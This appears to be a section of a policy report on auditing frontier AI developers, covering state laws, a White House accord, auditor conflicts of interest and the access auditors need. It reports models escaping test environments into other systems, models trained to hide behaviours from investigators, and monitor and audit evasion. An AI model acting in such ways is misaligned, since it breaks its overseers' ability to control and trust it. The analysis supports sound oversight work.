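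The Act also leaves "substantially" undefined. Suppose a developer's framework requires a named officer to approve each release, and the developer obtains approval for nine of its ten releases in a year. One auditor may well call 90 per cent compliance substantial. Another might reach the opposite conclusion because the unapproved release was the company's most capable model. Both could defend their view from the text. The list of material deviations will therefore often be more informative than the overall verdict, as long as the auditor treats lapses like this one as material.

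Developers can also change their frameworks during the year, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish the change on 30 March. To judge compliance, the auditor must determine which version was in force at each release, and should check that the developer did not backdate a change written after the release.

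There is still a good case for starting from the developers' own commitments, because experts have not agreed on how capable a model must be to be too dangerous to release, and a threshold fixed in law could soon be wrong. Under the Act, the attorney general can sue a large developer that violates its own framework. This gives a published commitment more force than a voluntary policy and makes it harder for a company to quietly drop an inconvenient test. However, the risk of being sued also gives the company's lawyers a reason to weaken the commitments before publication, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

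The required assessment of internal controls gives the auditor more room to criticise. It must cover whether senior staff have real power, which the auditor can examine even if the framework is vague. For example, the auditor could report that the officer responsible for stopping dangerous releases receives the test results only after the launch date is announced. This would be useful to the state even if the developer had kept every promise in its framework.

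### Penalties

Civil penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can incur a penalty by breaking its own framework, failing to have an audit, failing to publish a compliant document, making a forbidden false statement or failing to report an incident. An excessively redacted report might count as a non-compliant document. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the Act gives injured people no right to sue under it.

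For any company subject to the audit, the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so its effect may depend more on publicity than on the amount. An unfavourable report does not itself trigger a penalty or stop a release. The attorney general would have to treat the auditor's findings as evidence of a violation and prove that violation in court, perhaps having read only the redacted version of the report.

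### California regulates the auditors

Illinois will require audits without approving the auditors, while California has done almost the reverse. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813, Chapter 179 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that can assess AI systems and models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

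California's Government Operations Agency must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If the agency waits until that day to open the register, auditors will have no time to register before the ban takes effect. The agency will charge annual fees and give each auditor a registration number. The public will be able to report misconduct, according to CalMatters's digest of the bill.

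The August text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, defines an AI auditor broadly enough to include universities and non-profits as well as companies and individuals, but it defines a covered audit more narrowly. If a developer asks a laboratory to test whether a model can write malicious software, and the test isn't meant to satisfy a state law, the laboratory would probably not need to register. A firm that audits a Californian developer solely to satisfy Illinois law would probably not need to register either. The first Illinois audits could begin a year before California is required to have its register.

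Neither California law requires a developer to undergo an audit. According to BSA, a software industry association that opposed both bills, amendments of 24 August made explicit that SB 813 lets companies develop, deploy and operate AI systems in the state without hiring a verification organisation. The amendments also removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety, and instructions for the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. The remaining scheme resembles accreditation. A state agency decides which organisations are fit to verify AI systems and when to suspend those organisations, but the criteria for judging the systems will have to come from elsewhere.

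BSA considered even this premature, arguing that a Californian regime would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still taking shape. This is a fair concern for a certifier that works in several states, which might have to prove its competence separately in each. OpenAI, whose auditors the laws may affect, supported both bills. A register with a complaints procedure would benefit buyers chiefly by making it possible to exclude an auditor who repeatedly signs misleading reports, although a registration number alone would not show that an auditor is good at the job.

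### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

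webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. In the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems. This commitment followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments, in Anthropic's case into other organisations' systems.

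The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. The third is an outside "auditor or evaluator" that independently assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company corrects any faults. If the internal team plays down a broken control, the outside auditor can still report it directly to directors who do not run the company day to day.

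The accord leaves most of the auditor's task undefined. Its third layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has an outsider assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A monitor designed to catch one dangerous request in ten is operating as intended if it catches one in ten. Illinois also judges a developer largely by its own plans, but unlike the accord, it requires the developer to publish them, so outsiders can see how modest they are.

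The accord also does not settle what makes an auditor independent, what access the auditor needs, how often audits must take place or who outside the company will see the results. The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" matters because a company might hire a laboratory to run cybersecurity tests on one model and count this as the third layer, even though nobody had examined whether staff respond to the monitor's alerts. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

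The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news outlet Semafor, calls the agreement a "nonbinding accord". By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene the independent board committee to review compliance.

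The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will need. An experienced auditor could point out weak standards while they are still in draft, so this order need not cause trouble. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice. Stan reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

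### The federal position

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. The accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but proposed no bill or timetable. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and Newsom has also called for federal rules. If the federal government adopts audit and incident-reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, the state can designate them, and a developer may then comply with the federal rules instead. A developer that chose this route and broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act. The accord in its present form is unlikely to qualify for designation, because it is voluntary and none of its four layers requires companies to report incidents to a government.

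## Choosing and paying the certifier

Illinois will let each large frontier developer choose and pay its own auditor, and most voluntary schemes work the same way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this arrangement as common in third-party auditing, from company accounts to food safety. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports truthfully may lose the client.

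### How a certifier loses its independence

Suppose the housing contractor asks for quotes from two certifiers, one that failed a third of its applicants last year and one that failed none. The contractor can hire the lenient one without offering a bribe or even mentioning the result it wants. Certifiers notice who gets hired, so they have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. They can also cut their prices by testing less, since a client who only wants the badge gains nothing from extra tests.

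Illinois forbids a fee that depends on the audit's results, but the hope that a favourable report will lead to next year's contract still adds to the pressure on a certifier. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two credit-rating agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

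A certifier may also end up judging its own work. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. A firm that advised the contractor to rely on a filter would be embarrassed, along with its client, if it later found that the filter misses half of the risky answers.

Individual examiners can have conflicts of interest even when their firms do not. An examiner who hopes to work for the developer has a reason not to anger its managers, and one who used to work there may be examining a safeguard that a friend built. But banning people from moving between developers and certifiers would exclude many of those who best understand frontier models.

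A certifier that takes no money from the developer may still depend on it for access. A university laboratory invited to test each new model for four weeks may worry that a harsh report will reduce its next invitation to four days. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A laboratory that needs the next invitation to continue its research programme arguably depends on the developer operationally.

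Outsiders seldom see the contracts or job offers, but each of these conflicts can leave public traces.

| Conflict | Sign that an outside reader can look for | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The client selects and pays | The client changed certifier soon after an unfavourable report, or paid too little to cover the tests described | The old certifier raised its price or lacked the right skills |
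| Future work is at stake | The certifier sells the client other services, or earns a large share of its income from that client | The other services are small and separate staff provide them |
| The certifier helped design the controls | The client's earlier announcements or policy documents name the certifier as an adviser | The advice concerned controls outside the scope |
| Staff move between the two | The lead examiner recently worked for the client, or joined it soon after signing | The person worked on an unrelated product |
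| Access depends on goodwill | No law or published agreement guarantees access and the right to publish, or access shrank after a critical report | A security incident led the client to restrict all visitors |

These signs suggest where a certifier might be biased, but they do not show that any particular finding is wrong. Somebody has to repeat the measurement to find that out.

### The Gujarat trial

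Duflo and colleagues did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported the readings to the state regulator.

The system already had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper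 audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably reporting readings they hadn't taken.

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to this rule in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
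2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

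The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same colleges back-checked a sample of these ordinary audits without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the pollution auditors reported with the pollution the colleges measured under both systems.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41 per cent did. Auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73 per cent of plants, while only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. They seem to have chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

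The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 readings in 100. The improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with better ones, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. But some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new system placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

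About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and still exceeded the limits. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also contributed to the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

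The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. The trial therefore shows that better audits can reduce pollution when a regulator is already willing to act on them, but it did not test what they would achieve without such a regulator.

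The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The parts also seem to depend on each other. If auditors face back-checks but plants can still choose among them, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business. If a central body assigns auditors but pays them less than an audit costs, they still have to skip readings.

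### What carries over to AI

AI certifiers have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, and the trial gives good reason to think that changing who hires and pays certifiers would make their reports more honest. The trial also gives reason not to rely on licences and rotation, since Gujarat's ordinary auditors were subject to both and still filed many false reports.

A back-check would work well for some findings about AI. Suppose a certifier reports that a filter blocked 190 of 200 requests for help with a cyberattack. A second team could send 200 new, similar requests to the same version of the filter. If it blocked only 120, the certifier would have to explain the difference.

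Other findings can't be checked against a measurement such as a pollution reading. Two careful teams can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate without either having made a mistake. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. If certifiers earned more by agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to avoid unusual conclusions, including correct ones. Paying certifiers for accuracy is therefore better suited to operational facts, meaning checkable statements about a system in use, such as its error rate or monthly incident count.

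Random assignment is harder in a small market. In the first year of the trial, 42 firms audited several hundred plants, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and few organisations can examine them. If three certifiers are qualified, but one has advised the developer and another is fully booked, a random draw can only pick the third. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, arguing that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. By that standard, there may be no fully qualified certifier to assign.

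Because certifiers would have so few clients, it would also take years to learn which ones are accurate. An auditor in Gujarat submitted readings on several pollutants from several plants every season, so a pattern of errors soon showed up. A certifier that examines two developers a year produces far fewer results to compare, and a single discrepancy might be due to chance.

Back-checks are also riskier in AI than in textile plants, where a second visit reveals little that a rival could use. A second team inside a frontier developer adds people who could leak details of its models or safeguards. A regulator could limit this risk by back-checking only the tests that need no confidential access, but then it couldn't check findings from the developer's internal records.

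### When untrustworthy companies seek certification

Gujarat's plants had to be audited. Voluntary certification has a further problem, because the companies that apply may be worse than those that don't. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this among websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy practices.

Edelman, who sat on the advisory board of the company SiteAdvisor, used data from its automated tests of websites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without one. The difference remained when Edelman accounted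 for a site's popularity and compared only complex sites, which can fail such tests in more ways.

The condition for a seal to be informative is simple. Let *s* mean that a site has the seal and *t* that it is trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*),

so that trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Edelman's figures show the opposite. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

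The selection happens in two steps. First, a dubious site may have more reason to apply, because a site that collects email addresses to sell needs to reassure its visitors, while a shop that people already trust gains little from a seal. Second, the certifier approves the dubious site. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year, which it would not earn from a site it turned away. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. By its own account, none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

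Visitors should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, but Edelman suggests they learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation these companies gave the seal. Edelman found none of the 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures cover all members, not just the popular sites in the main comparison. Edelman judged past members by their current behaviour, so some early members may have improved since joining.

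TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed on average and that every successful one had to make changes before certification. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's results, because a certifier can reject some applicants and still approve too many bad ones. TRUSTe could have defended itself better by pointing to its criteria, which covered privacy policies and did not limit junk mail or bundled software. A site could meet all of them and still fail Edelman's tests. Visitors who took the seal to mean that a site was safe misunderstood what it covered.

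Client payment alone does not explain the result. BBBOnLine, a competing certifier, also charged its clients, but only 3 of its 287 popular members (about 1 per cent) were untrustworthy. It examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, but BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's poor results. But its approach was hard to expand. Applicants faced a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed its privacy programme to new members.

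In AI, this kind of selection is most likely among the many small companies that sell agents and can choose whether to seek a badge. Large frontier developers don't have that choice under the Illinois Act, which requires them all to undergo an audit, but they can still choose a lenient auditor.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for other companies.

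Six days after the essay appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may want good relations with the companies that supply the models. Because Accenture is large, Anthropic's fees may be a small part of its income, but the unit doing the evaluations could still depend heavily on them. To judge financial dependence, an outside reader would therefore need to know the unit's income as well as Accenture's.

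In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

Chiodo told Krywko that embedded evaluators would go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat trial showed that auditors respond to better incentives, but it gives little reassurance about capture because its auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, hardly enough time to form ties with the staff.

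Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators who work alongside employees can ask why a test was dropped and notice who avoids the question. Rotating the evaluators every year or so might limit their friendships with employees, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Another important difference from the banking precedent is that Anthropic chose its own evaluators when it carried out Amodei's proposal. Bank supervisors work for a public authority, and the bank cannot replace them with more agreeable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation. A law could make the arrangement much more like bank supervision, but only if it also took the choice of evaluator away from the company.

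Anthropic keeps the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what evaluators publish, though Amodei says it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo believes that reserving any such right defeats the purpose of outside evaluation. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

METR's first reports after the October announcement partly support both sides. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It could also say, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help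 competitors, so readers must largely trust METR's judgement. METR published these reports about three weeks after the announcement, too soon to show whether METR's staff will remain as willing to disagree after a few years.

### A clearinghouse that assigns and pays

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. The proposal comes closest to the Gujarat model because the client would no longer choose the auditor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic similarly wants developers to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, and wants a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

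The opt-in fee is a weakness because a developer could leave the clearinghouse and take its money with it, whereas plants in the Gujarat trial could not return to their old auditors when they disliked a report. If one large developer supplied a quarter of the budget, the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep that developer happy. A compulsory fee would solve this problem but would need an act of Congress.

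Political influence is another risk. The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors under government oversight, partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But an administration that controlled the clearinghouse could assign lenient auditors to friendly companies and strict ones to companies that criticized it. Choosing auditors by public random draw would make this harder, if enough of them were qualified.

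The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that other proposals would give the testing to a single independent or semi-independent body. Developers could not then shop for a lenient evaluator. However, other organisations might lack the skills or access to discover that body's mistakes.

### Registration and professional accreditation

California's planned register does not change who selects or pays the auditors. Gujarat's ordinary auditors were registered too, and the regulator's power to remove them did little good while nobody repeated their measurements. The same could happen in California despite its complaints procedure, because buyers are unlikely to complain about a report they don't know is false.

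Audit firms also want professional standards. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of the quality of each firm's work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors in Gujarat faced this danger, because one who took every reading could not compete with one who sold a complete report for less than the readings cost.

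These firms would also profit from the rules they recommend, since an expensive accreditation process would keep out new competitors, including small research groups that may be better at testing models. Desai acknowledges that smaller developers may be unable to afford a costly assessment. The firms' financial interest may explain why they ask for higher qualifications and closer review while leaving the client free to choose the auditor, though it does not make their proposals wrong.

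An accreditor could still borrow one part of the Gujarat system by requiring a second firm to repeat a random sample of each certifier's tests, instead of only reviewing the certifier's paperwork. The second firm could repeat tests on a publicly available model with little more than an ordinary customer account, but it would need the developer's permission to repeat any work done inside the company.

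## Getting access to the system, the records and the staff

A certifier's conclusions depend on what the developer lets it query, read and run, and on whom it may interview. An auditor in Gujarat could take a sample of a plant's wastewater, but a frontier model runs on computers that the developer controls, and most outsiders have only the access a paying customer gets.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the first full case that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a system and study the outputs. In their terms, grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, and white-box access adds all of it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, data, documents and internal test results behind the model.

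Later writers use these labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls access "grey-box" if it includes a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class access to a model's reasoning traces as black-box, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues classes it as grey-box. Readers therefore can't tell what access a certifier had if its report mentions only "grey-box access", and the certifier would do better to list what it could do.

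### Queries only

With black-box access, a certifier can measure how often a housing assistant misstates a tenancy rule, or how many requests for malicious software get past a filter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the system's outputs are direct evidence about the system. Documents can't replace it, since a design document may describe a filter that someone has since switched off.

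Queries prove failures much more easily than they prove safety. A single answer containing working malicious software shows that the system can produce it. Suppose instead that the certifier sends *n* questions, drawn at random from those that users ask, and finds no failures. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean answers, the certifier can say that the assistant probably fails less than once in 1,000 questions. This is useful to tenants, but it says little about attackers, who do not choose their questions at random. It also says little about a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off.

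Casper and colleagues add that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study a system's parts separately. If the system refuses a request, the auditor may not know whether a filter blocked it, the model declined it, or the model lacked the knowledge to answer. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the filter.

A developer can solve part of this problem without giving access to the model's internals. For Charnock and colleagues, black-box access also includes a switch that turns the filters off and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. An ordinary customer account offers neither, and its query limits may prevent reliable measurement.

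### Reasoning traces and output probabilities

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can help a certifier tell whether a model failed a test because it was unable to do the task. If the steps contain a correct method for breaking into a server but the final answer contains a wrong one, the low score understates the model's ability.

A trace with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. Traces may also be getting less informative. Krywko reports that older models' traces sometimes showed that the model had recognised whom it was talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit laboratory Transluce, says newer models' traces no longer show this, though the models still adapt their behaviour to the person.

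Access to output probabilities helps a certifier measure how often a model gives rare answers. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a certifier that only reads answers would need about 30,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A certifier that can read the probabilities could calculate the answer's probability almost immediately by multiplying those of its tokens. But this calculation covers only one wording, and the model could give the same instructions in thousands of others.

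### Weights and fine-tuning

A certifier with access to the weights can search for failures systematically. It can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use those calculations to look for inputs that make the model fail. It can also change the model's internal activity directly, or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

Fine-tuning a model lets a certifier check the developer's claim that it lacks a dangerous capability. A model that appears unable to explain how to grow a pathogen may only have learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. If the model still can't give the explanation after a determined attempt to fine-tune it to do so, the developer's claim is much more credible. This test matters most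 where someone might steal the weights or where customers can fine-tune the model.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Querying the model can only turn up examples of pandering. The auditor could instead train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still succeed. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

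A certifier with complete access to the weights still cannot tell from them who approved the model's release, or whether the contractor's look-up tool fetches the right tenant's file.

### How the black-box argument has held up

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much different tools help an investigator. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid confessing to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

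The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. Its best result, 58.0 per cent, came with a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models the researchers had trained on documents describing the behaviour, but made little difference on models trained on example conversations. One of these tools, meant to make the target more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

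These results are a reason not to assume that seeing a model's internals will make every auditor more effective, but they leave much of the 2024 argument intact. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence that its tools had found. None of the tools fine-tuned the target, and the investigator was looking for a hidden habit, not measuring what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The most successful tool also had to bypass the chat format, which a customer account may not allow.

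In practice, access has changed unevenly. Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond queries and limited documents. Brundage and colleagues reported that most evaluators still had the same access as the public at the end of 2025. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided raw reasoning traces and non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training.

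### Internal documents and logs

Documents and logs let a certifier check claims about what the developer did. If a developer reports that its model failed a biology test, the full transcripts may reveal that the testers gave it one attempt and no tools. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions. A list of every test the developer ran can reveal that it reported only the favourable results.

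Developers often provide much less than this. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is easy for the developer to make and reveals no secrets, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. They also found no frontier developer that had told evaluators anything about its training data beyond general facts, such as which topics the data covered or left out.

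Even a certifier who receives every record will find gaps, because nobody writes down everything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that documentation describes a system's intended design and may not show how the system performs under stress.

### Interviews with staff

Interviews can show whether the people who approved a release studied the test results, which minutes and checklists may not reveal. But interviewees may misremember, repeat what a manager has told them to say, or fear for their jobs. A certifier can reduce these problems by choosing whom to interview, meeting them without their managers, and comparing their accounts with records from the time. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR drew on interviews with key employees as well as written answers and internal documents. An auditor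 in Illinois may have no right to interviews.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and independence in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | Time and rough cost | What a reader can conclude | What could still go undetected |
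|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Queries to several versions, with reasoning traces, output scores and filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Standard tests and a document review found no glaring problem in one system | Abilities that only sophisticated methods bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Months at least; $1 million or more | The auditor gathered most of the evidence directly, and the company followed its policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
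| **AAL-3, high** | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; all relevant staff | Several years; several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment or hardware |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

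Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. One possible test for these companies is whether they have produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art. They think AAL-4 may be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

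In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach that level, and acknowledged that some other industries would not call such work an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. With prompt investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators now have some of what AAL-3 requires, including a continuing presence and a view of decisions as staff make them. However, AAL-3 also requires authority to examine any system or decision, and funding from someone other than the developer, and Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic says no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

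The scale conflates the breadth of an examination with confidence in its findings. A certifier may need only a week to become almost certain that a filter blocked 190 of 200 test requests, yet readers might discount this finding because it is labelled AAL-1. They might also assume that every sentence in an AAL-2 report rests on months of work. Certifiers could prevent both mistakes by giving each conclusion its own level. The level matters much less when a certifier finds that a safeguard failed, since one successful attack through a customer account proves that it can fail.

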